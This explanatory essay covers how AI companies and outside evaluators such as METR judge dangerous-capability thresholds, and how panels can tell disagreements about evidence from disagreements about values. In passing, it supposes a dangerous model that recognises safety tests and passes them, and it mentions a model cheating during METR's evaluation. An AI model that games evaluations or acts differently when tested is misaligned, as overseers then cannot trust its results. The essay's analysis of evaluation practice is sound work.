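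People who accept all the trial's figures can still disagree about whether CB-1 has been crossed. A sceptic can say that the trial is the best evidence available and that nobody has shown significant help to novices. Someone more cautious can reply that the upper end of the trial's range would be significant help, and that companies have since released much stronger models. Anthropic and OpenAI have both taken the cautious side for now. Repeating the trial with current models and more participants would be more useful than another written test.

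### Has AI doubled the pace of AI research?

Anthropic's threshold for AI research and development depends on whether AI has caused a sustained doubling in the pace of progress. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that it had seen no such doubling and that Opus 5.5 was not close to replacing its researchers and engineers. The model scored 55.8% on an internal test made from engineering problems that Anthropic's staff had solved. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace research staff would score 85%.

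Outsiders can accept the 55.8% figure and still question the 85% figure. Also, a model that scored 70% and left the hardest problems to people might double the pace of research long before it could replace any of the staff. METR made a similar objection to Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which had argued mainly that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research. METR pointed out that progress could still speed up enormously if AI ran all the experiments and people only chose the direction.

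That report relied primarily on a survey of 16 Anthropic staff, because most of the company's autonomy tests had become too easy for Opus 4.6. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Five of the 16 initially chose an answer above the lowest option, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It concluded that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

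METR found several problems with this:

- An answer of "unlikely" could mean anything from 0% to just under 50%, so sixteen people who all thought the chance was 45% would have produced a clean "no".
- The survey's title and opening line told staff that Anthropic would use it to decide on the threshold, and the key question appeared under a heading about abilities "we don't expect to see".
- One of the five never directly answered the question in the follow-up, so the accurate result was fifteen answers below 50% and one unknown. METR expected Anthropic to correct this.
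- People are poor judges of how much AI helps them, as METR's trial with software developers had shown.

Following up only on the high answers pushes the result down even if nobody felt any pressure, because it corrects mistakes in only one direction. Some of the other eleven may have misread the question too, perhaps by imagining a much harder threshold, but nobody asked them. The sample is also small. If a tenth of all the relevant staff thought the model met the threshold, there would still be a 19% chance that none of 16 randomly chosen people did.

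METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, based on its own tests and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a field of research. Zvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, likewise thought that Anthropic had been right to release the model, but that its process was breaking down and could not be trusted to get the next major release right. Anthropic's weak argument is tolerable in this case because its conclusion was true, but using the same argument for a model near the threshold would be a problem.

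Anthropic has since published an R&D Automation Index, which estimates the share of its research that AI leads under human supervision. The index stood at 26% in August 2026. It is an improvement because it replaces the opinions of 16 people with a continuing measure of actual work. But Anthropic's own models make the ratings, and they might overrate work by similar models or miss people's contributions. To measure any bias, human raters could assess a random sample of projects without seeing the model's ratings.

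The index also doesn't measure pace. Suppose AI does a share *s* of the work in no time at all and people do the rest at their old speed. Research then takes 1 − *s* as long as before, so the pace rises by a factor of

1/(1 − *s*).

With *s* = 0.26 this is 1.35, well short of a doubling, which would need *s* = 0.5. If AI also made people 1.5 times as fast at the other 74%, the pace would rise by a factor of 1.5/0.74, or just over 2. An index of 26% is therefore consistent with Anthropic being far below the threshold or having just crossed it. The formula is crude, because faster researchers may end up waiting for computing power and AI may do work that nobody would otherwise have done.

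The trend in the index matters as well as its level, because Anthropic's policy, as Zinner describes it, also counts a doubling that the company expects. The index had risen from about 1% to 26% in roughly half a year, and if that rise continued, it could pass 50% fairly soon.

OpenAI assesses the same danger by testing models on tasks. Astra solved 78% of 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. OpenAI puts this score below its indicative cut-off for the High level. The two companies' measures can't easily be converted into each other, so a government could not use them to tell which company is closer to automating its research.

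### Outside evaluators

A company that finds its model has crossed a threshold may have to delay it, restrict it or spend more on security, so it has a reason to set the threshold high and to interpret evidence as showing that the model falls below it. A company can also have a reason to overstate the danger, because calling a model "too dangerous for general use" makes it sound impressive. Readers therefore can't correct for the conflict of interest by always assuming that a model is slightly more dangerous than the company reports.

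Outside evaluators help with the measurements but rarely make the decision. Irregular and SecureBio tested Astra and reported scores. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation on whether Astra's safeguards were good enough for release, and the company's leadership decided.

Companies also have to agree to the terms on which evaluators work. Before the release of Opus 5.5, METR had ten business days to test it on five tasks, under an unpaid agreement (METR, 2026). METR wanted to know whether using the model would dramatically speed up research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text.

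Anthropic decided that the model had not crossed the threshold, and in its documents it describes METR's findings as consistent with that decision. METR says in its note on the evaluation that the work was not meant to verify compliance with any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies. Both statements can be true, but someone who read only Anthropic's would probably think METR had endorsed the decision.

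METR saw confidential material when it reviewed the February risk report, and Anthropic could veto publication of the review. To its credit, Anthropic let METR publish its criticisms and removed nothing. A veto still makes the published record harder to trust, because readers might not learn about a review that a company had blocked. METR wants future agreements to let companies remove only sensitive details.

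METR's August review called it plausible that the threshold had been crossed, whereas Anthropic had reported no crossing. Most of the researchers on both sides leaned towards "not crossed", so they may have disagreed less about the evidence than about how much doubt should count. Anthropic treats its models as having reached CB-1 because it cannot confidently say that they haven't. If it had applied the same rule to the pace of research, a plausible crossing might have been enough for it to treat that threshold as crossed.

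## Telling disagreement about evidence from disagreement about values

If METR and Anthropic differed mainly over how much weight to give doubt, another measurement would not have settled their dispute. Before paying for a new test or another round of forecasts, a panel needs to know whether its members disagree about evidence or about values.

Suppose two advisers disagree about whether a new AI model gives novices significant help in making a biological weapon. There are four kinds of reason why they might:

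| Source of disagreement | How it might arise here | What could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Only one of them has read a confidential test report | Sharing the report |
| Priors or models | Both have read it, but only one thinks written tests predict success in a laboratory | An experiment on that point, or much more evidence |
| Definitions | One means "faster than with a search engine", the other "impossible without AI" | Restating the claim |
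| Values | Both see a 5% chance of significant help, but only one would delay the release | Negotiation, or a decision by somebody with the authority to make it |

The advisers might share the report, agree on a definition and still be as far apart as before.

### Sharing all the evidence and staying apart

Bayes' rule describes how a person should respond to new evidence. In terms of odds, it is

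odds after the evidence = odds before it × likelihood ratio,

where the likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false.

In this example, Karim puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.12% and Lena puts it at 20%, which were the final median forecasts of the sceptics and the concerned participants in the 2023 adversarial collaboration. Karim's odds are about 0.0012 and Lena's are 0.25, or 208 times as high. Both then read the same new evidence and agree that it is ten times as likely to appear if a catastrophe is coming as it is if no catastrophe is coming. Karim's forecast rises to 1.2% and Lena's to 71%. The gap between them has grown from 20 percentage points to 70, although neither has made a mistake.

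As long as they agree on every likelihood ratio, Lena's odds will stay 208 times Karim's. Evidence strong enough to bring Karim up to 20% would bring Lena to 98%. Raising both above 95% would take evidence about 16,000 times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if one is not. Reassuring evidence would narrow the gap between their probabilities much sooner. If it were 25 times as likely if no catastrophe is coming, Lena would fall to about 1% and Karim to 0.005%.

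People can also disagree about the likelihood ratio. Suppose Karim and Lena both think there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous, and then its developer reports that it passed every safety test. Karim thinks a safe model would pass them all 90% of the time and a dangerous one 30% of the time, so he lowers his estimate to 3.6%. Lena thinks a dangerous model would recognise the tests and pass them all 90% of the time, while a safe one would make a mistake somewhere and pass them all only 60% of the time, so she raises her estimate to 14%.

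### Aumann's agreement theorem

In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved a result that seems to leave little room for such disputes. If two people have the same prior, both follow Bayes' rule, and their current probabilities for an event are *common knowledge*, those probabilities must be equal. Common knowledge means that each person knows the other's probability, knows that the other knows hers, and so on without end.

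Two people can resolve a disagreement about evidence by sharing their probabilities, without showing each other the evidence itself. For example, two testers might both start by thinking that a model is as likely to be dangerous as safe. Each privately runs a different test that gives the right answer 80% of the time. One test indicates danger and the other indicates safety, so the first tester announces an 80% chance of danger and the second announces 20%. Each can now work out the other's test result. The two results cancel out, so both testers return to 50%.

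People can agree on a probability, and know that they agree, without having used all their information. If two coins are tossed and two people each see a different one, both will say there is a 50% chance that the coins match, and each will know that the other says so. If they told each other what they saw, they would know whether the coins match. A panel that has agreed on a number may therefore still gain from pooling its evidence.

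The sceptics and the concerned participants stayed far apart after eight weeks, so at least one of Aumann's assumptions must have failed, most likely the common prior. In the theorem, a prior includes expectations about what evidence one would see in each case, so Karim and Lena had different priors about the safety tests even though both began at 10%. The participants likewise disagreed about how much an argument with many theoretical steps should change a forecast. Real people evidently have different priors, although philosophers dispute whether rational people can.

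The participants did not always follow the rules of probability either. The sceptic's forecast, for example, was lower than the average of the forecasts he or she might later hold. Trust also matters, because Lena's 20% gives Karim a reason to raise his own forecast only if he thinks she has noticed something he missed. If he thinks long arguments impress her too easily, her forecast is evidence about her judgment more than about AI.

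Participants gave weight to the opinions of their own side. The Forecasting Research Institute thinks this more likely reflects respect for their peers' information than simple deference.

### When a probability is high enough to act on

Karim and Lena's forecasts do not determine what either of them would do. Let *C* be the cost of a precaution that turns out to be needless, and *L* the loss from omitting one that turns out to be necessary. If the danger has probability *p*, omitting the precaution has an expected loss of *pL*, and taking it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*C*. Taking it is therefore better when

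*p* > *C*/(*C* + *L*).

(*L* is the loss minus what the precaution would have cost. For a $1 million safeguard against a $50 million loss, *C* is 1, *L* is 49 and the cut-off is 1/50.)

| If the loss *L* is | Cut-off | Karim, at 0.12% | Lena, at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000*C* | 0.10% | Acts | Acts |
| 10*C* | 9.1% | Does not act | Acts |
| 2*C* | 33.3% | Does not act | Does not act |

Lena takes a precaution whenever *L* is more than 4 times *C*, and Karim does when *L* is more than about 832 times *C*. They disagree only when the ratio is between those two figures. Above that range both take the precaution, and below it neither does, even though her probability is 167 times his.

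One sceptic in the 2023 study made a similar point, arguing that policy should be the same whether the chance of AI killing 60% of humanity is 1% or 25%, because "both forecasts easily cross the threshold of being 'too damn high'". Under the rule, both forecasts exceed the cut-off for any precaution where *L* is more than 99 times *C*. If *L* is only 20 times *C*, the cut-off is 4.8%, so only the 25% forecast would justify the precaution.

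Two people who agree on the probability of danger can also disagree about whether to act. Oda and Pavel both see a 5% chance that a model is dangerous. Oda thinks omitting a needed precaution would be 50 times as bad as taking a needless one, so she would take the precaution at any probability above about 2%. Pavel thinks it would be five times as bad, so his cut-off is 16.7% and he would not take the precaution. If they agree about how long a delay would last and how many people might die, they disagree only about values. But if Pavel sets *C*, the harm of a needless precaution, high because he expects a delay to help a less careful competitor, his *C* depends on a forecast, and evidence could change his mind.

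### The Denver police bullets

A dispute in Denver shows how an organisation can handle questions of evidence and values separately. In 1974 the city's police department decided to change its handgun ammunition, on the grounds that its round-nosed bullets too often failed to stop people from shooting back. The police chief recommended hollow-point bullets, claiming that they flattened on impact and so penetrated less, stopped people more effectively and were less likely to ricochet. Opponents, including the American Civil Liberties Union and minority groups, called them outlawed "dum-dum" bullets that caused worse injuries. Denver Public Library's *Ordinance to Prohibit the use of hollow-pointed ammunition by Denver Police* (1974) records a proposal to ban them. There were public hearings, and each side found ballistics experts to support it.

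Dhami and Mumpower (2018), in *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making*, describe how Hammond and his colleague Leonard Adelman intervened. The two psychologists thought people were confusing what a bullet should accomplish with what each bullet would do. Policymakers had ended up judging ballistics without being qualified to, while ballistics experts were making policy judgments and doing it poorly.

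Hammond and Adelman's procedure, which they published in 1976, had three steps:

1. They found out from policymakers what mattered in a bullet. The answers were stopping effectiveness, the risk of serious injury and the risk to bystanders.
2. They had ballistics experts rate each bullet on each of the three.
3. They gave the three aims equal weight and combined the weights with the experts' ratings.

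With invented ratings from 0 to 100, where higher is better, the last step looks like this:

| Bullet | Stopping | Avoiding serious injury | Protecting bystanders | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old round-nosed | 30 | 50 | 48 | 42.7 |
| Hollow-point A | 90 | 20 | 22 | 44.0 |
| Hollow-point B | 60 | 65 | 64 | 63.0 |

Hammond and Adelman identified a bullet that stopped people more effectively than the old one and was less likely to cause serious injury or endanger bystanders. The police department and the city council accepted it, and the police began using it.

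Luckily, the chosen bullet beat the old one on all three aims, as bullet B does in the table, so people with very different values could all prefer it. But the choice between A and B depends on the weights, because A would win if stopping effectiveness received more than about 59% of the total weight.

Equal weights also favored some values over others. Dhami and Mumpower report that the experts' ratings for serious injury and for harm to bystanders were almost perfectly confounded. Counting them as separate aims gave about two-thirds of the weight to what was nearly a single consideration. Someone who cared mainly about police officers' safety could reasonably have objected to this weighting.

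Critics could also dispute the facts. In a November 1975 letter, Paust argued that the severity of a wound depends on how much energy the bullet releases in the body, and that "the Denver bullet" released much more than an ordinary round. He may not have meant the bullet that Hammond and Adelman recommended. Experts later disagreed about how to measure stopping power. According to American Rifleman's *Throwback Thursday*, Martin Fackler, who led the US Army's wound ballistics laboratory, objected to federal studies that ranked bullets solely by the temporary cavity they made in gelatin. If all the members of a panel relied on such a measure, they could agree and still be wrong.

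Other critics object to any such division of the work. One complaint, in a book summary from Carleton University, is that it is naive to treat elected officials as embodying citizens' preferences, particularly on issues the public has not thought about. Thacher (2014), in *Perils of Value Neutrality*, argues that some concepts both describe and evaluate. Calling a relationship a friendship is partly saying that it is good, and a researcher who measures only how often two people choose each other's company may miss what matters about it. "Serious injury" and "significant help to novices" are arguably such concepts too, since somebody has to judge what is serious or significant before an expert can count it.

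Mazur, Marino and Becker (1981), in *Separating Disputes over Facts from Disputes over Values*, argue that facts and values don't need to be separated completely. Values do no harm in a factual statement if all sides share them or if they are too subtle to affect the decision. The authors consider it enough to remove blatant values and word each claim so that somebody could refute it.

Mazur had tried this as a referee in a dispute over whether high-voltage power lines harm people's health. Marino and Becker, who opposed the lines, first claimed that the lines' electric and magnetic fields "can cause biological effects". Experts on the other side objected that no study could disprove this, because a study would have to rule out every possible effect. Marino and Becker then named a type of line and an exposure of as little as five years, and listed measurable differences in things like growth,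 stress and reaction time. Two of the opposing experts found this claim specific enough to say they thought it was false. The exchange also cleared up a misunderstanding when one expert denied ever holding a view that Marino and Becker had attributed to him.

But the experts who defended the lines then refused to debate the facts in public, partly because they thought the exposure would help the other side. Mazur and colleagues conclude that many technical controversies are mainly about political goals, and that an impartial report would be most useful to people who have not yet taken a side. The exercise was small, and two of the three people who later judged it largely successful had been parties to the dispute.

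### Can scientists leave the values to others?

Hammond and Adelman's division of labour assumes that experts can do their part without making value judgments. The philosopher Richard Rudner had denied this in 1953. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. People should demand more certainty that a drug contains no deadly ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call this the argument from *inductive risk*.

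In the hacking example, Ines would act only if a crossing was more likely than not, which under the decision rule implies that she thinks a missed danger and a false alarm are equally bad. Jonas's 5% cut-off implies that he thinks a missed danger is 19 times as bad as a false alarm. When either of them declares that a model "has crossed" or "has not crossed" the threshold, the declaration therefore depends partly on how bad they think each mistake would be.

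Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists do not need to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report a probability and let other people apply their own *C* and *L*. He pointed out that the same hypothesis can bear on different decisions. A batch of polio vaccine might be pure enough to give to animals but not to children, so no single standard of proof would suit everyone who needs the result.

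Jeffrey's advice would improve many announcements about AI, including METR's, which used the word "plausible". But values can enter before anybody states a probability. A pathologist classifying a borderline tissue sample can lean towards calling it cancer or healthy, and that choice affects any later calculation of the risk.

Douglas notes that by 1980 "value-free science" meant science free of *non-epistemic* values. Under this ideal, scientists could favour a theory for qualities such as simplicity, but not because of the social consequences of being wrong. She rejects this ideal too, because those consequences are relevant to choices scientists have to make throughout their work.

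Evaluators of AI make many such choices. METR had to decide how to count the attempts in which GPT-5.6 Sol cheated, and OpenAI had to decide whether a refusal to answer a question about viruses counted as knowledge. Either choice can change whether a model is judged to have crossed a capability threshold.

*The Myth of Objective Scientists*, in Issues in Science and Technology, objects that Douglas's example of air pollution is too easy, because the remedy is cheap and policymakers would probably adopt it anyway. If a remedy is costly and creates winners and losers, advisers who act on their own values may only politicise the advice further. Winsberg (2024), in *Managing Values in Science*, questions the common assumption that the relevant values can be "packaged for transfer" between scientists and the public.

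Jeffrey seems right about the final verdict, and Douglas seems right about the steps before it. An evaluator can publish the result under each option for a few large choices, as METR did with cheating, but not for the hundreds of small decisions in a long evaluation. That is a good reason to let people with different values help design the evaluation.

### What podcast guests disagree about

People in the AI debate often suspect that their opponents simply have different values. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong tested this on the Lex Fridman Podcast, a series of long interviews with technologists, scientists and others. They used 491 episodes, released between April 2018 and March 2026, and sorted the premises of the guests' arguments into five types. The examples in this table paraphrase Yann LeCun, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy and the investor Marc Andreessen:

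| Premise type | Example | Share of root disagreements over existential risk | Share of premises in the same arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Making AI more useful also makes it more controllable (LeCun) | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecast | Superintelligence will emerge gradually (LeCun) | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Factual | Complex software has never stayed free of bugs indefinitely (Yampolskiy) | 19.0% | 38.6% |
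| Evaluative | Extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof (Andreessen) | 11.1% | 16.6% |
| Definitional | Claims that nobody can test are speculation, not science (Andreessen) | About 4% | About 5.5% |

Causal beliefs and forecasts account for about two-thirds of the root disagreements, although they make up less than 40% of the premises. Claims about current facts account for a much smaller share of the root disagreements than of the premises.

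The researchers used three language models to obtain these figures. DeepSeek and Claude each summarised what a guest had said about AI's risks and effects, then extracted the guest's conclusions and the premises behind them, including unstated premises the argument needed. GPT-4.1 compared the two versions with the source and produced a final one. After removing irrelevant material, the researchers had 1,943 conclusions.

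They then paired every optimistic conclusion about existential risk with every pessimistic one from a different person, and had the models decide whether one speaker could consistently hold both. The models found 7,526 of the 9,182 pairs inconsistent. For these pairs, the models looked for premises that contradicted each other and checked which contradictions would disappear if the speakers settled another one. The contradictions that would not disappear are the *roots*.

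The models found seven contradictions between LeCun's and Yampolskiy's views and traced them to three underlying disagreements. Four of the seven depended on whether AI will advance gradually enough for safety measures to keep up. The other two underlying disagreements were about whether well-behaved AI systems could contain rogue ones, and whether people's record of finding countermeasures to new technology applies to a disaster that allows no second chance.

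To check the extracted arguments, two doctoral students analysed 30 of the summaries themselves and then looked at the models' output. In November 2025, one or both were only partly satisfied with 11 of 109 chains of reasoning. After the team revised the system, both accepted 196 of 200 without reservation, and neither found anything invented.

That is good evidence that the models can extract arguments from a summary. But the students did not check the later steps, in which the models decided which premises conflicted, what type each conflict was and which conflicts were roots. The 40.1% depends on all of these steps. A useful next test would have people classify a few hundred of the conflicts without seeing the models' answers.

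### The dispute over AI companions

The podcast guests argued differently about AI companions, chatbots that people use as friends or partners. Causal beliefs were again the largest source of root disagreements, at 42.3%, but forecasts made up only 10.7%, slightly less than their share of the premises. Evaluative claims made up 25.6% of the premises but 33.4% of the conflicts, and definitions also made up a larger share of the conflicts than of the premises.

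Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the companion-chatbot company Replika, argued on the podcast that conversations with AI can reduce loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman worried about AI's growing presence in relationships because he thinks contact with real people is preferable. He disputed whether feeling less lonely thanks to an artificial partner is the good people should aim for, not Kuyda's measurements, so a larger trial of the chatbot would not change his mind.

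The results for AI companions are less certain than those for existential risk. They rest on only 36 optimistic and 29 pessimistic conclusions, and the excess of evaluative and definitional conflicts could be due to chance. An earlier version of *Why They Disagree*, which covered only existential risk and jobs, reported no significant disagreement about moral values in either debate. The companion results are still a reason not to extend that conclusion to every dispute about AI.

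### Values that the method could miss

Speakers often leave their values unstated, so an analysis of transcripts might mistake silence for agreement. Koçak and her co-authors partly address this by having the models reconstruct missing premises, and 42.5% of the evaluative premises were ones nobody had stated. But the models could only supply a value that made the argument work. "Human extinction is unacceptable" would work for almost everyone without showing how much a person would give up to reduce the risk. Oda and Pavel would both agree with it and still make opposite decisions.

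The choice of topic also affects the result. Most of the conclusions about existential risk concerned how great the danger is, and people arguing about that naturally appeal to causes and forecasts. Values matter more when people argue about what to do. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and the investor Ray Dalio both expected AI to eliminate jobs. In a comparison of their views, two of the four root disagreements were causal, and the other two concerned whether the change was desirable and whether it called for urgent action.

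The models classified Andreessen's demand for extraordinary proof as evaluative, but it is about how much evidence a claim needs before people should believe it, which is the subject of Rudner and Jeffrey's dispute. The researchers acknowledge that their five types do not separate disagreements about the world from disagreements about what counts as good grounds for a belief.

*Motivated reasoning*, the tendency to reason towards a conclusion one already wants, is harder to detect. If an investor dislikes regulation and therefore comes to believe that AI will advance slowly, his disagreement with a regulator will look like a difference in forecasts. MacCoun (1998), in *Biases in the Interpretation and Use of Research Results*, reviews cognitive and motivational biases of this sort and notes that not all are improper. Podcast guests from industry were less likely to be pessimistic, perhaps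 because their interests influenced their beliefs, because they know more about the technology, or because optimists are more likely to join AI companies. The researchers analyse the reasons people give and make no claim about why people hold their views.

Group loyalty raises the same problem. Someone who adopts the forecast of people she admires can later give good causal reasons for it. To look for this, a panel could ask members to judge a study's design before they see its results, then check whether anyone changes their judgment after learning which side the results favour.

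The researchers also cite the 2023 adversarial collaboration, in which months of discussion could have revealed hidden values, as independent evidence that causal models and forecasts drive the dispute. It does support their view that moral conflict is not the main cause, since sceptics and concerned participants alike thought extinction would be terrible. But it also found differences in worldview, such as how quickly people think the world usually changes and how far they trust theoretical arguments. These differences in priors and standards of evidence would probably appear in the podcast study as causal or factual conflicts, like the one between LeCun and Yampolskiy over which historical pattern applies to AI.

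This makes the finding less encouraging. Koçak and her co-authors suggest that people can resolve disagreements about forecasts as evidence accumulates, and can narrow disagreements about causes through research. But Karim and Lena would need a great deal of evidence, and people with different models may disagree about which view it supports.

### A procedure for a panel

A panel can find out a good deal about its own disagreement in an afternoon:

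1. Write down a single claim, with a date and a result that would refute it.
2. Ask each member privately for two numbers: the probability that the claim is true, and the cut-off above which they would take the precaution.
3. Let members share their evidence, and then ask for the probabilities again.
4. Ask those who are still far apart what they believed beforehand, how much each main piece of evidence moved them, and what test would move them further.
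5. Work out what each member would decide with another member's probability, and then with that member's cut-off.

Members should give their cut-offs before they see the evidence, so that nobody can adjust the standard to suit the result.

In the dispute between METR and Anthropic, the claim might be "By 15 July 2026, AI had caused a sustained doubling in the pace of progress". Anthropic's policy also counts a doubling that the company expects, so the expected doubling needs a separate claim. Combining the two claims would produce a disagreement about definitions.

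Anthropic would then show the panel as much of its internal evidence as it could. Some members might still see the 26% of research led by AI as a sign of a doubling, while others might think that researchers were spending the time they saved waiting for computing power. This would be a disagreement about models, which the panel could test by comparing how long similar projects took before and after the company adopted its newest AI systems.

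Neither organisation published a probability or a cut-off, so suppose that a reviewer ends up at 35% and would act above 10%, while a company researcher ends up at 15% and would act above 50%:

| | Reviewer's cut-off, 10% | Company researcher's cut-off, 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer's probability, 35% | Treat as crossed | Do not treat as crossed |
| Company researcher's probability, 15% | Treat as crossed | Do not treat as crossed |

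If the two exchanged probabilities, each would make the same decision, but if they exchanged cut-offs, both would change their decisions. With these numbers, their disagreement about the evidence does not affect the decision, and a better measurement would help only if it moved the reviewer below 10% or the company researcher above 50%. The reviewer's cut-off implies that missing a real crossing would be nine times as bad as a false alarm, while the researcher's implies that the two mistakes are equally bad. They would do better to discuss what the extra security would cost, what could go wrong without it and who would bear each loss.
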